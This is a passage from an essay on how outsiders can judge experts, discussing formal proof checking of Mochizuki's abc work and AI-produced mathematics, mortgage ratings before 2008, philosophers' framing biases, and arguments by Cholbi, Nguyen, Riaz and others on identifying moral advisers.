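In 2025, Mochizuki endorsed formalizing his theory in Lean. A complete formal proof of the abc conjecture would be very hard to dismiss, because the conjecture uses only ordinary arithmetic. Everyone could agree on what had been proved without having to judge whether the intermediate definitions matched the concepts they were named for. Formalizing only part of the theory would be less decisive. Critics and supporters could both accept that the code was valid and still disagree about whether its definitions captured what Mochizuki had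 meant, which is close to their current dispute. A failed attempt would not settle much either, since a correct proof can be too laborious to formalize.

By October 2026, Nguyen's contrast between good proofs and mechanically generated ones was out of date. OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that it was publishing 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, so a reader can run the checker and then needs help only with what the statement means. OpenAI cautioned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and an expert still has to read those. Trusting them because the other results passed the checker would be risky, since one reason a result might lack a formal proof is that its argument does not work.

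Number theory is thus less subtle than Nguyen thought, at least where somebody has formalized the proofs. It is not isolated either. The encryption method RSA uses theorems about prime numbers to scramble messages and recover them, and anyone can see that the recovered message matches the original. This supports the theorems that RSA uses, many of them centuries old, but gives almost no support to Mochizuki's theory. A long, unformalized proof that only a handful of specialists claim to understand, and that no technology uses, is much closer to being an island than number theory as a whole.

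### Mortgage finance

In the years before 2008, banks bought thousands of home loans, pooled them, and sold investors the right to a share of the repayments. They divided each pool into layers and paid investors in the top layer first, so those investors would lose money only if a great many borrowers stopped paying. Most investors relied on rating agencies instead of examining the loans themselves, and the agencies gave most of the top layers AAA, the grade for the safest bonds.

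This was a license in a field that outsiders could not easily check, and for a while its record seemed good. AAA ratings on ordinary company bonds had been reliable for decades, and while house prices were rising, even borrowers in difficulty could usually sell or refinance. When house prices fell across the country, defaults rose everywhere at once. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

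That figure came too late to help the investors, and the agencies had earned their earlier record on a different product. Their reputation for judging companies was little evidence that they could judge a pool of mortgages whose risks depended on the whole housing market.

Millgram attributes the crash to outsiders' inability to check high-end finance, but there are at least two competing explanations. One is that the rating agencies had an incentive to give favorable ratings, because the banks that issued the securities paid them and could take their business elsewhere. Investors needed no mathematics to see this conflict of interest, but they could not have used it to identify which ratings were wrong.

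The other possibility is that the insiders were wrong too. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) compared how managers in mortgage securitization bought and sold their own homes between 2004 and 2006 with how stock analysts and lawyers did. Managers who knew a crash was coming should have sold, or at least avoided buying. On average they did neither, and some groups increased their exposure to housing. This suggests that a typical insider, asked for honest advice in 2005, would have told outsiders that housing was safe.

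That is a problem for a simple version of Millgram's explanation, in which the experts know the truth and the public cannot find the right experts. It is less of a problem for his wider picture, in which specialists cannot check one another. The lenders knew how carelessly they were making loans, the modelers knew what their formulas assumed about house prices, and the investors knew neither. Each group might have been competent at its own job while nobody was in a position to notice that their work did not fit together. Mortgage finance could have failed for that reason, with outsiders no worse placed than many insiders.

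A few investors did bet against the mortgage market. John Paulson's hedge funds made billions of dollars this way in 2007, and he became famous as someone who understood what others had missed. In 2011 some of the same funds lost heavily. A single correct prediction, even a very profitable one, is weak evidence of general skill, especially when journalists pick out the winner afterwards from thousands of people making bets.

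Finance meets neither condition for a cognitive island, because anyone can eventually see the losses, and pension funds and homeowners depend on its results. Nguyen's term "cognitive swamp" fits, as long as it is not taken to imply that finance had reliable experts for outsiders to find.

### Philosophy

Philosophy has no outside test, such as whether a building stands, to show who was right about free will. Experimenters have therefore tested philosophers' consistency, much as Hodgson did with wine judges. They present what should be the same problem in different ways and check whether the answers change.

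The best-known problem involves a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, you can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, you can stop it only by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. People who read the footbridge case first tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly than people who read the side-track case first, even though the right answer should not depend on the order.

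Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared several hundred professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. They varied the order of cases like these, of cases about acting and failing to act, and of cases about people who behave identically but have different luck with the consequences. The order affected all the groups about equally. It even affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, although philosophers normally cite such principles as reasons for their verdicts.

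*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015) addresses the objection that philosophers earn their reputation by careful thought, not by quick answers to questionnaires. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They also added a well-known problem about wording, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people. One program will certainly save 200, and another has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the original study, 72% of participants chose the certain program when they read that 200 people would be saved, but only 22% chose it when they read the equivalent description that 400 would die.

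The philosophers were as susceptible as the other academics to both order and wording. Neither the delay nor familiarity with the problems helped. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the matter, or that it was their area of expertise, were no less susceptible. This last result is a particular problem for novices, who would naturally look for an adviser with those qualities.

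Later evidence is slightly more favorable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann (2022), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested specialists in ethics and laypeople for five well-known biases. The specialists showed some of the biases, but in some cases did slightly better than laypeople. So the training may help with certain mistakes, though much less than one would hope for people who think about these questions professionally.

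Another defense of the philosophers is that someone who has just condemned pushing the man may reasonably condemn turning the trolley too, for consistency, since both sacrifice one person for five. But two equally careful philosophers can still reach different conclusions because they saw the examples in a different order, and a novice who consulted only one of them would not learn that the other disagreed.

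The experiments also cover only a small part of what philosophers do. Philosophers draw distinctions, find mistakes in arguments and work out what a position implies, often over years and in response to critics. They rarely settle a question by giving a verdict on one unfamiliar case. Someone could be good at all of this and still judge two trolley problems differently depending on which came first. None of the studies tests whether novices can recognize these abilities, and telling a useful distinction from an empty one seems to take some practice in philosophy.

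Outsiders can therefore test philosophers to some extent, because anyone can see when a philosopher has answered the same question in two ways. But a consistent philosopher may still be wrong, and most of the questions people bring to philosophers have no test of the answer itself. Philosophy's isolation also varies by subject. Philosophers helped to create modern formal logic, which computer scientists use to design circuits and programming languages, and anyone can see that computers work. That gives outsiders some reason to trust philosophers about which inferences are valid, but not about free will or the nature of beauty, because no machine depends on philosophers being right about those subjects.

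## How a beginner could find a moral expert

A person can go through life without an opinion on free will, but people often have to answer moral questions by a deadline. A daughter may have to decide today whether doctors should keep treating her unconscious father. If some people are better than others at answering such questions, she has good reason to want their advice.

However, *Moral Expertise* (Watson and Guidry-Grimes, 2018) distinguishes three ways of being good at morality: knowing a lot of moral philosophy, living a good life, and helping other people make better moral decisions. The daughter needs someone who is good in the third way. A professor may know the theories about the value of life and still be little use at a bedside, where he also has to deal with the family's religion, the law and a patient whose wishes are unclear. A kind person may have no idea how to advise anyone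 else.

### The credentials problem

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that people in the daughter's position can never find such an adviser. He granted that there can be moral experts, meaning people whose moral advice is very reliably correct, even if they sometimes make mistakes. His argument rests on an unstated assumption, which appears here as the third step:

1. Non-experts cannot tell good moral advice from bad, or good moral reasons from bad ones, so they cannot tell who the moral experts are.
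2. Moral experts can recognize one another, but they do not need one another's advice.
3. Everyone is either a moral expert or a non-expert.
4. So nobody who needs a moral expert can find one.

Cholbi called this the credentials problem. Asking an adviser for reasons would not get the daughter around it, because fake experts have reasons too, and she would need moral ability to see what was wrong with them. Choosing someone who seems clever would not help much either, since Nguyen cites Julia Driver's observation that seeming intelligent is a poor sign of moral expertise.

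Cholbi did not consider indirect calibration, in which outsiders trust particle physicists because working reactors depend on their physics. Nguyen therefore assumes that morality is isolated as well as subtle, and calls the result the strong credentials problem.

Patients' recoveries are little evidence that a hospital's moral advice is good, even though hospitals depend on such advice. According to Watson and Guidry-Grimes, the body that accredits American hospitals requires them to have some way of dealing with ethical concerns, usually a committee. Anyone can see whether patients recover, but most would recover whether or not the committee was right about consent or the end of life. Their recoveries are about as much evidence for its advice as safe voyages are for a shipping company's astrologer. The assumption that morality is isolated therefore looks reasonable, at least for hospitals.

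If the strong argument worked for morality, it would work for every cognitive island, and Nguyen thinks this shows that it is flawed. Music may be an island too. Nguyen has plenty of musical training, but he is always asking other trained musicians which albums to buy, who makes good jazz guitars and who is the best voice teacher in town. Cholbi's reasoning implies that he should either be unable to identify musicians worth asking or have no use for their advice.

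### Advice among people who already know something

Nguyen replies that the argument treats expertise as all or nothing. It is plausible only because it uses "non-expert" in two ways. If the word covers everyone short of full expertise, many non-experts can recognize at least some good advice. If it covers only complete novices, most people are neither experts nor non-experts. The argument needs a single meaning that makes all its premises true, and there doesn't seem to be one. Real experts are also imperfect, so they sometimes need advice too.

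He supports this with three cases. In Faster, a student has plagiarized and says he did not understand how citation works. His teacher must decide at once whether to report him to the dean. The teacher's friend Samantha nearly always reaches the same moral conclusions as the teacher, but she takes moments, while the teacher can take a month. Samantha recommends giving the student another chance, and the teacher takes her advice.

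The teacher can tell that Samantha is reliable because he has compared her answers to earlier questions with those he eventually worked out himself. He still needs her advice because he has no time to work out an answer now. This is a convincing counterexample to the claim that people who can recognize good advice have no use for it. However, Samantha's record is only as reliable as the teacher's slower judgment. If both are too lenient with students, their answers will match even when both are wrong.

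In Blind Spot, an example Nguyen adapts from Karen Jones, a man is morally perceptive in general but keeps telling jokes that turn out to be racially offensive. He plans to wear a Day of the Dead costume for Halloween and asks his friend Jed about it. Jed says it is insensitive. The man can't see why, but he trusts Jed and goes as Thor instead.

He cannot judge Jed's views on race directly, but he knows that Jed is clear-sighted about other moral matters, has a sense of humor and does not overreact, so he infers that Jed is probably right about race too. The inference works only if people who are good at one part of morality tend to be good at others. Nguyen thinks this is likely, and points out that the parts of a field can be connected to each other even when the field is isolated from other fields. But the connection may be weak, since a man can be scrupulously honest about money and still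 be contemptuous of foreigners. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, also allows that someone might be an expert on the morality of war or corporate accounting and no better than average on anything else.

The case also depends on the man knowing that he has a blind spot. He found out by noticing that he had hurt people. Someone with a blind spot that nobody has pointed out would not think to ask Jed.

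Jed doesn't have to be an expert on everything. Jones and Schroeter (2016), in *Moral Expertise*, argue that objections to moral expertise look stronger than they are because philosophers focus on all-in judgments, which are verdicts about whether an act is right, all things considered. It may be hard to show that anyone is an expert at these, but it is much easier to believe that Jed notices when a costume is likely to insult people.

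In Corroborate, a woman's spouse has said something that hurt her, and she wonders whether she is being oversensitive. She describes the conversation to her friend Jenny, who agrees that the remark was subtly malicious. The woman decides to raise it with her spouse that evening. She had already formed a tentative view and wanted to know how far to trust it, so she isn't replacing her judgment with Jenny's. Nguyen thinks people use moral advisers this way more often than they simply defer to them. Jenny's agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, though, because she has heard about the remark only from the person it hurt.

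Nguyen compares the woman's uncertainty to a "blurry spot", an area where a person's judgment works but not very well. He thinks most people have a blurry spot about themselves. When he is absorbed in writing a philosophy paper, he can be rude without noticing until other people tell him, and then he can see it for himself.

He adds that the silence of trustworthy friends can be evidence too. He draws on Sanford Goldberg's argument that people can learn from not having heard something. You know that no meteor hit a major city yesterday because somebody would have told you by now. Similarly, if your friends are perceptive and would tell you if you had behaved badly, their silence is some reason to think that you haven't.

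Other people's silence is better evidence that you behaved well the more likely they would be to speak up if you hadn't. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that you were rude at dinner. If your friends would have told you four times out of five, and would never have complained without cause, their silence lowers the chance to about 8%. If they would have told you only one time in ten, it lowers the chance to about 28%. An employer whose staff never criticize him can probably learn just as little from their silence.

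Cholbi's 2018 chapter does not discuss these cases, but it offers a way to resist them. He considers the saying that a lawyer who represents himself has a fool for a client. A lawyer with a personal stake in a case may need another lawyer, but Cholbi says this is not really an expert deferring to an expert, because the stake makes her less reliable and so in effect a non-expert for that case. He could say the same about the woman in Corroborate.

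Counting the lawyer as a non-expert while she seeks advice saves the claim that experts need no advice, but it gives up the claim that non-experts can't find experts. She can still choose a good lawyer. Whichever way Cholbi describes such people, someone who needs an expert can find one.

How much trust an adviser asks for also matters. Watson and Guidry-Grimes describe a dispute between Linda Zagzebski, who thinks that an authority's word should replace a person's other reasons for a belief, and Jennifer Lackey, who thinks it should be weighed along with them. Lackey imagines a pastor with a reputation as a moral expert who says that women are morally inferior to men. Even a listener who is no expert has good reason to reject this. If Lackey is right, the daughter can start with an adviser she is unsure about and stop listening if the advice is plainly terrible, though this won't protect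 her from advice that is wrong in ways she cannot detect.

### Who remains helpless

Nguyen concedes that a complete novice on a cognitive island still cannot identify an expert. He thinks this matters less in morality than elsewhere, because hardly anyone considers himself a complete moral novice. Cholbi himself now says that basic moral knowledge is widespread. Nearly everyone knows that there is something wrong with deceiving people, hurting them or breaking promises, whether or not they act on it.

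In music, by contrast, someone who knows nothing may want to learn an instrument and need a teacher. Nguyen also mentions macroeconomics as a possible island. Many voters would readily admit that they know nothing about it, and in an election year they would like to know whose policies to believe. They can see that the unemployment rate fell, but they can't tell whether a policy caused it.

His reply therefore depends on people having some real moral competence. Their believing that they have it is not enough.

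### Judging advisers by their advisees' lives

The philosopher Amber Riaz has proposed a test that requires very little moral competence. Several philosophers, including Sarah McGrath, hold that moral judgments can't be checked independently the way a forecast can be checked against the next day's weather. Riaz thinks a beginner can check an adviser independently by looking at the lives of people who have followed the adviser's advice. She has in mind a close-knit, fairly traditional community where acquaintances know a great deal about one another's affairs.

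Suppose a man has stopped speaking to his sister after a quarrel over their mother's house. A neighbor advises him to apologize and offer her half of the house. He does so, and within a few months he is sleeping better, his sister visits every week, and their children have become friends. Nothing else important has changed in his life. Given what everyone knows about families, and what the neighbors know about this one, the best explanation of the improvement seems to be that the advice was correct.

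One success could be luck, but luck becomes a poor explanation if a high proportion of this neighbor's advice turns out to be correct by the same test. Riaz concludes that the adviser's moral knowledge best explains such a record. This is inference to the best explanation, which is how a doctor infers measles from a rash and a fever. Riaz uses it twice, first to infer from a change in someone's life that the advice was correct, and then to infer from a series of correct answers that the adviser has moral knowledge.

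Riaz admits that observers need some moral judgment to do this, but she thinks the judgment is so elementary that they still need the expert. This seems right, since the neighbors can see that the family is better off reconciled even if they didn't know how to reconcile it. If her test works, morality is not perfectly subtle, so it is not a perfect cognitive island.

However, people sometimes disagree about which changes are good. Suppose a wife leaves an overbearing husband, then goes back to him on an elder's advice and stops arguing with him. In a community that values obedience, she and her neighbors may count this as a success. People could avoid such disagreements by counting only things that nearly everybody wants, such as health, sleep and friendship. But these show only whether advice was good for the person who took it, and advice can be good for someone without being morally right.

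It is also hard to know what caused the changes. People tend to ask for advice when their lives are going unusually badly, so many of them would have felt better after a while anyway. Talking to a sympathetic listener may also help, whatever the listener recommends. Riaz specifies that nothing else significant should have changed, but this condition does not rule out either explanation.

An adviser's success rate helps beginners judge her only if she has advised many people. Suppose 70% of people in a crisis are doing better a year later no matter what anyone advises. If 16 of an adviser's 20 advisees have improved, her success rate is 80%, but an adviser whose advice made no difference would do at least that well about 24% of the time. To learn more, the neighbors would have to compare her advisees with similar people who got no advice or different advice, and few villages have enough people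 with similar problems.

The most serious difficulty is judging advice that benefits people other than the person who receives it. An accountant asks whether to report her employer for cheating its pensioners, and her adviser says she should. She loses her job and her friends at work, while thousands of strangers keep their pensions. Neighbors who look only at her life will conclude that the advice was bad. Judged this way, an adviser who always told people to look after themselves might well have a better record than one who sometimes told them to make sacrifices. Looking at more cases would not correct this error, because the test would still favor the adviser who recommends self-interest.

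Riaz recognizes that what is morally good often differs from what is good for the person acting. The neighbors could count the effects on everyone, but then they would have to decide how many pensions outweigh one career, and people consult moral experts to answer questions like that. The neighbors might also never hear about the pensioners, and they can't yet check the effects on people who will be born in a hundred years.

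The test is most useful for problems where doing right usually makes the people nearby better off, such as family quarrels. An adviser who has often helped with these is probably worth consulting about the next one. Consulting her about euthanasia, like trusting Jed about the costume, assumes that people who are good at one part of morality tend to be good at others.

### Asking advisers to explain themselves

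The daughter could also examine how an adviser argues. In his 2018 chapter, Cholbi says that moral experts need to know the correct or best moral theory and use it when they advise people. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, an expert must accept that right acts are those that best promote welfare and appeal to this in her advice.

Dien Ho had argued that experts can manage without such a theory, as physicists do. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, but nobody concludes that physics has no experts. Cholbi replies that physicists can disagree about theories while agreeing about what they observe. People who consult a moral expert are often unsure about the moral equivalent of observations, such as whether it is wrong to hasten a dying patient's death at her request. A moral theory is also supposed to explain why an act is right or wrong, whereas a scientific theory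 might be acceptable just because its predictions come true.

He grants that people settle many moral disagreements without mentioning theories. But they look for an expert when their ordinary judgment has failed because the problem is new or their intuitions conflict. He thinks an adviser can then help only by explaining which principles apply.

Cholbi contrasts this with particularism, Jonathan Dancy's view that morality has no defensible principles and that a fact which counts against one act may count in favor of another. A particularist might have excellent moral judgment, but she could not explain her advice by appealing to a principle, and a counterexample from another case would prove little, so non-experts would find it very hard to know whether to trust her. Cholbi thinks this shows that someone can have moral knowledge without giving other people good grounds to rely on her, but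 not that particularism is false.

When advisers do explain themselves, a non-expert can look for certain failings. Cholbi mentions advisers who contradict themselves, treat similar cases differently without being able to say why, or can't answer simple objections. The daughter might ask why it would be acceptable to withhold a treatment but not to stop it once it has started, and see whether the adviser can answer.

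This is a considerable retreat from the idea that non-experts have nothing to go on. But Cholbi acknowledges that supporters of rival theories may pass such tests equally well. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant could both give the daughter consistent, well-defended advice and still tell her to do opposite things. Such tests also favor people who are good at explaining. A nurse with thirty years' experience with dying patients might give better advice than either philosopher but be unable to state the principle behind it.

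Iltis and Sheehan go further and hold that an account of expertise about what people ought to do must say what moral truth is and how anyone finds it out. That is a reasonable demand on a theory, but the daughter cannot settle what moral truth is before choosing whom to ask.

### Trusting an adviser's training

If training in ethics makes people's moral views more accurate, the daughter could look for someone who has had it. Vogelstein argues in *The Nature and Value of Bioethics Expertise* (2014) that bioethicists are moral experts, in the sense that their views about what is right are, other things being equal, more likely to be correct than other people's. But he thinks this expertise is useful in only a fairly limited range of cases.

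A qualification in bioethics would then be a credential that a complete novice could recognize. But she would still need a reason to believe that the training works, and the people best placed to tell her are those who have had it. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training and experience help people acquire it. The philosophers disagreed about what the expertise consists of. This is weak evidence for an outsider, since members of most professions would probably say that their own training is valuable.

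Vogelstein also thinks bioethicists can correct moral misconceptions among doctors and nurses. This suggestion depends less on bioethicists having better moral views. Watson and Guidry-Grimes describe a case where such correction might help. A 60-year-old woman asks to stop kidney dialysis, although it would probably keep her alive for years. It is unclear whether she is capable of making the decision, and no one has the authority to make it for her. Her doctor regards her request as equivalent to suicide and refuses it. Because she is agitated, he gives her a sedating drug before the next session. A nurse anonymously requests an ethics consultation.

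A bioethicist could point out that many people distinguish refusing treatment from killing oneself, and ask the doctor whether he would say the same of a patient who refused surgery. The doctor can consider the distinction himself, without taking it on trust, and decide whether it changes his mind.

### Experts on what follows from what

In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) agrees with Cholbi that there is no generally reliable way to find out which group of people has the most accurate moral beliefs. He therefore looks for something useful that moral philosophers could do even if their beliefs were no more accurate than anyone else's.

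Mintz-Woo distinguishes between strong and weak moral experts. A strong expert knows the correct moral theory and can use it to make sound arguments, meaning arguments with true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. A weak expert knows several theories that might be correct, along with the relevant facts, and can reliably work out what each theory implies. He thinks moral philosophers are well suited to being weak experts because knowing these theories is a large part of their job.

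For example, a beginner wondering whether to eat meat might be attracted to the view that morality is an agreement among people who can keep agreements. A philosopher could point out that this view seems to exclude infants as well as cows. She could then explain how its defenders try to include infants, and whether those attempts would also include cows. She might add that rival theories have equally awkward implications. It is up to the beginner to decide which combination of theory and implications is most acceptable.

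This avoids much of the credentials problem, because the person only has to know which philosophers reason well, and that is easier to check than which of them have the right values. If a utilitarian claims that her theory handles a case well, he can ask one of its critics, who has every reason to point out a mistake.

There is also some evidence that philosophers reason well. Mintz-Woo cites Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), who found that studying philosophy predicts stronger reasoning skills. Their earlier review could not determine whether philosophy improves people's reasoning or attracts people who already reason well, but this doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good reasoner. Mintz-Woo accepts that philosophers are subject to biases, including the effects of order and wording that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, but he thinks these probably affect philosophers' verdicts more than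 their ability to tell what follows from a premise.

*Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* (2021) challenges the idea that philosophers could understand moral problems better than other people without also judging them better. If understanding and judgment are connected in this way, a weak expert, who has the better understanding, should also have some of the strong expert's advantage in judgment. This is plausible when people go wrong by overlooking an implication, but less so when they start from a false principle, since reasoning well may only lead them to apply it more thoroughly.

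The same limitation applies to the people who receive the advice. Mintz-Woo expects them to judge the implications by their own values, and to treat an unwelcome implication as a reason to reject a theory. A man who believes that only his own nation's suffering matters could learn from a philosopher what this belief implies in a war. He might be horrified and give up the belief, or he might find nothing wrong with the implications and act on them.

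## How to recognize someone who knows more than oneself

In Faster, Blind Spot and Corroborate, people trust a friend's moral judgment because it has mostly matched their own. Nguyen notices that this seems to limit what they can learn about the friend. If a man can rate an adviser only by comparing her answers with his, he will see every disagreement as her mistake. He could recognize that she is as good a judge as he is, but never that she is a better one.

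Nguyen calls this the agreement problem. It seems to make advice useless on any question where the man already has an opinion. If the adviser agrees with him, her opinion adds nothing, because he chose her for thinking as he does. If she disagrees, he has to lower his estimate of her, at least on that question.

The claim that a second expert's agreement adds nothing is weak even without Nguyen's reply. A patient may choose a second doctor because he has usually agreed with her first doctor. But if he examines her without seeing the first doctor's notes, his diagnosis is still new evidence.

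### What disagreement shows about an adviser

Nguyen says that the philosopher Thomas Kelly suggested that moral disagreement shouldn't matter, because anyone who disagrees with you fails to qualify as your epistemic peer. Kelly's paper, *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), takes a milder view and concerns disagreement in general. Kelly defines epistemic peers on a question as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. He argues that someone who has examined the evidence thoroughly may reasonably keep a belief that a peer rejects. That person can conclude that the peer misjudged the evidence this time and still regard her as a peer, just as two equally good chess players don't always draw. They would have reason to stop regarding her as a peer only if they came to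 think she was generally worse at judging evidence.

If the man blames the adviser for every disagreement, her supposed mistakes will add up, and he will eventually conclude that she is worse than he is. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, calls it absurd to reach this conclusion just by noting disagreements and assuming that the adviser made most of the mistakes. In a passage that the philosopher Benjamin Sherman quotes, Elga recommends that the man be as confident in his answer as he was, before thinking about the disputed question or hearing her answer, that he would be right if the two of them disagreed.

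Under this rule, an adviser can be a superior. If the man expected her to be right in three out of four disagreements, he should usually give way. But he needs some basis for that expectation. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, mentions comparing people's track records, but on a cognitive island the man would have to judge those records by his own opinion of who was right.

An outsider can partly judge an adviser by her circumstances instead of her answers. In the 2005 paper, Kelly says that people should give considerable weight to the judgment of someone who has more of the evidence, has studied it more carefully, or is less biased. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives an example. John has to grade a paper by Kevin, who has disrupted his class all semester. He worries that his frustration will make him too harsh, so he asks his colleague Stephanie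 what grade the paper deserves. John can see that Stephanie is less biased without comparing her grades with his. But he also has to believe that she can grade papers, since a stranger who knew nothing about the subject would be just as unbiased about Kevin.

The same paper argues that two people who know the same non-moral facts and are equally clear-headed are peers by Kelly's definition, at least in the cases that philosophers use to make moral deference look suspicious. Neither should simply adopt the other's moral opinion, because even philosophers who want peers to give way to each other recommend only meeting in the middle or suspending judgment. The paper leaves room for moral experts in other cases. Still, equal information and intelligence may not make two people equally good judges. When two equally clever and unbiased friends look at the same painting, one may see far more in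 it than the other.

### How the agreement came about

Nguyen uses three more cases in his own reply. He accepts that people first pick out an expert by agreement, but thinks they can then look at how the agreement came about.

In Challenger, a student's academic adviser, Scott, keeps producing new arguments against the student's considered judgments. The student usually decides that Scott's arguments are better than his own reasons and changes his mind. Looking back, he finds his original views naive. The two end up agreeing, but the better arguments nearly always come from Scott, and Nguyen takes this as a reason to think that Scott is the greater expert.

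This works only if it is easier to recognize a good argument than to think of one, which is often true. Someone stuck on a crossword can see at once that a suggested word fits. If a friend keeps suggesting words that fit, she is probably better at crosswords. But a crossword has crossing letters, which will usually expose a wrong word eventually. The student has no such check on Scott's argument, only his own sense that it is good.

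In Explainer, a man has strong moral intuitions that change between slightly different cases. He can't say why they change, and he worries that they are incoherent. His friend Judith shares the intuitions and explains them much better than he can, and her explanations seem right to him. Nguyen concludes that she probably understands the matter more deeply than he does.

She may, but a clever person can often find a principle behind a set of verdicts even when they are mere prejudice. The man could test her by describing new cases and asking her to predict his reactions. If she does well, she has understood his intuitions and not just made up a flattering story about them. Her success wouldn't settle whether his intuitions are correct.

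"Sensitive" describes a man who often thinks he has seen everything in a work of art until his friend Xiu points out details he had missed. He then sees that they matter, and his view of the work changes.

Xiu's case is the strongest of the three because he can check part of what she tells him. If she says the painter has repeated the green of the river in a woman's sleeve, he can look at the sleeve. Like the key in Hume's barrel of wine, the green sleeve is evidence that she notices more than other people. He still has to judge for himself whether the repetition makes the painting better.

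### What a rate of agreement can reveal

Even a simple count of how often two people agree can show that one knows more than the other. In an example with invented numbers, Ruth, a school principal, reads 100 complaints from parents and decides whether each deserves an apology. Her colleague Omar judges the same complaints separately.

Let p be Ruth's accuracy, meaning the share of complaints she decides correctly, and let q be Omar's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, their rate of agreement a is

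a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Solving for Omar's accuracy gives

q = (a + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

Suppose Ruth's accuracy is 0.7 and she and Omar agree on 66 of the 100 complaints. Then q = (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (1.4 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.4 = 0.9. Ruth can work out that Omar is considerably more accurate than she is, although she doesn't know the right answer to any particular complaint.

She can do this because she knows she is wrong about roughly 30 complaints, though she can't say which. An adviser who never made a mistake would disagree with her about exactly those complaints. Omar disagrees with her about 34 and is right about 27 of them. The table gives the expected results for advisers of different accuracy when Ruth's own accuracy is 0.7.

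| Adviser's accuracy | How often they agree | When they agree, chance that both are right | When they disagree, chance that the adviser is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 70% (Ruth's equal) | 58% | 84% | 50% |
| 90% (Omar) | 66% | 95% | 79% |
| 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

Neither half of the agreement problem applies here. Ruth can raise her confidence from 70% to 95% when Omar agrees with her. When he disagrees, she should usually change her mind, and she has no reason to think less of him.

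Under the table's assumptions, no adviser can agree with Ruth more than 70% of the time in the long run, so much higher agreement should worry her a little. If she and Omar agreed on 85 complaints, he would probably be making some of the same mistakes as she is, or she would be more accurate than she thinks.

The calculation assumes that every complaint has a correct answer and that only two answers are possible. If Ruth could also choose a partial apology, she and Omar could both be wrong and still disagree, so the formula would no longer hold.

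It also assumes that Ruth knows her own accuracy. Suppose she thinks she is right 80% of the time but is actually right 70% of the time. From the same 66 agreements she will calculate that Omar's accuracy is about 77%, and wrongly rank him just below herself. An overconfident person therefore does face something like the agreement problem. If Ruth's true accuracy is 50%, she can't use the formula, because everyone will agree with her half the time. If it is lower still, better advisers will agree with her less often than worse ones. On a cognitive island she has no answer key to check her accuracy against, though comparing several judges with one another can sometimes help.

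The assumption of independent errors is the hardest to satisfy. Ruth and Omar may share a background that leads them to the same mistakes. Their errors can also be correlated because some complaints are harder than others. Suppose that half are easy, and Ruth and Omar each get 90% of these right, while the other half are so hard that both of them are guessing. Each then has an overall accuracy of 70%. They will agree on 82% of the easy complaints and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. The formula would again put Omar's accuracy at 90%, although this time he is no better than Ruth. She could avoid the error by doing the calculation for the easy complaints alone, but she would have to know which ones were easy and how well she did on them.

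Finally, Ruth needs a lot of complaints. Even if all the other assumptions hold, someone no better than her would by luck agree with her on at least 66 out of 100 about 6% of the time. Each additional agreement raises her estimate of Omar's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, so a few chance agreements can change the estimate a lot. Few friends have written down separate answers to 100 moral questions. In ordinary life, the calculation is mainly useful for showing that one can detect a superior and should expect to disagree with her.

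### When understanding is only a feeling

Ruth and Omar answered separately, but in Challenger and Sensitive people come to agree after the adviser has talked to them, and a skilled persuader can also produce that agreement. Suppose a student's adviser is a charming cynic who convinces him every week that another of his scruples is childish. The student's earlier opinions now embarrass him, and the arguments that changed them nearly always came from the cynic, so everything that made Scott look like an expert is also true of the cynic.

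Nguyen's later paper *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) explains why the student might not notice. Nguyen uses "clarity" to mean the feeling of understanding something, which can occur without real understanding. He suggests that people use this feeling to decide when to stop thinking. Nobody can investigate everything thoroughly, so people continue while they feel confused and take clarity as a sign that they have probably done enough. Anyone who can produce the feeling artificially can therefore get people to stop before they find the flaws in what they have been told.

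Nguyen calls this a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. The experiments he cites are about something simpler, how easily people take in a statement. People are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a legible typeface. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach have argued that it is often sensible to rely on how easily a statement is taken in, as long as most of the statements people encounter are true. Doing so is less sensible around someone who chooses his words to exploit this habit.

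A person who understands a subject can see how its facts are connected, predict and classify new cases, and explain the subject to others. A manipulator wants his followers to feel that they have these abilities, and he has two advantages over an honest teacher. His system only has to seem right until they stop examining it, and he can make it as neat as he likes, whereas the teacher's account has to fit the facts.

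Conspiracy theories are Nguyen's clearest example. Once someone accepts that a secret group controls events, they can quickly explain almost anything, including why other people disagree with them. Nguyen quotes Mark Sargent, a flat-Earther, who told CNN that the universe had become "more manageable".

The feeling can mislead people even when nobody intends to deceive them. A university where Nguyen once worked made departments report their teaching results as scores. Its database linked the scores to official goals such as critical thinking, and those goals to the university's "core values". Filling in the scores made him feel that he grasped how everything fitted together. He adds that people willing to speak in such terms seem more expert, especially to outsiders, because the institution is already set up to understand them.

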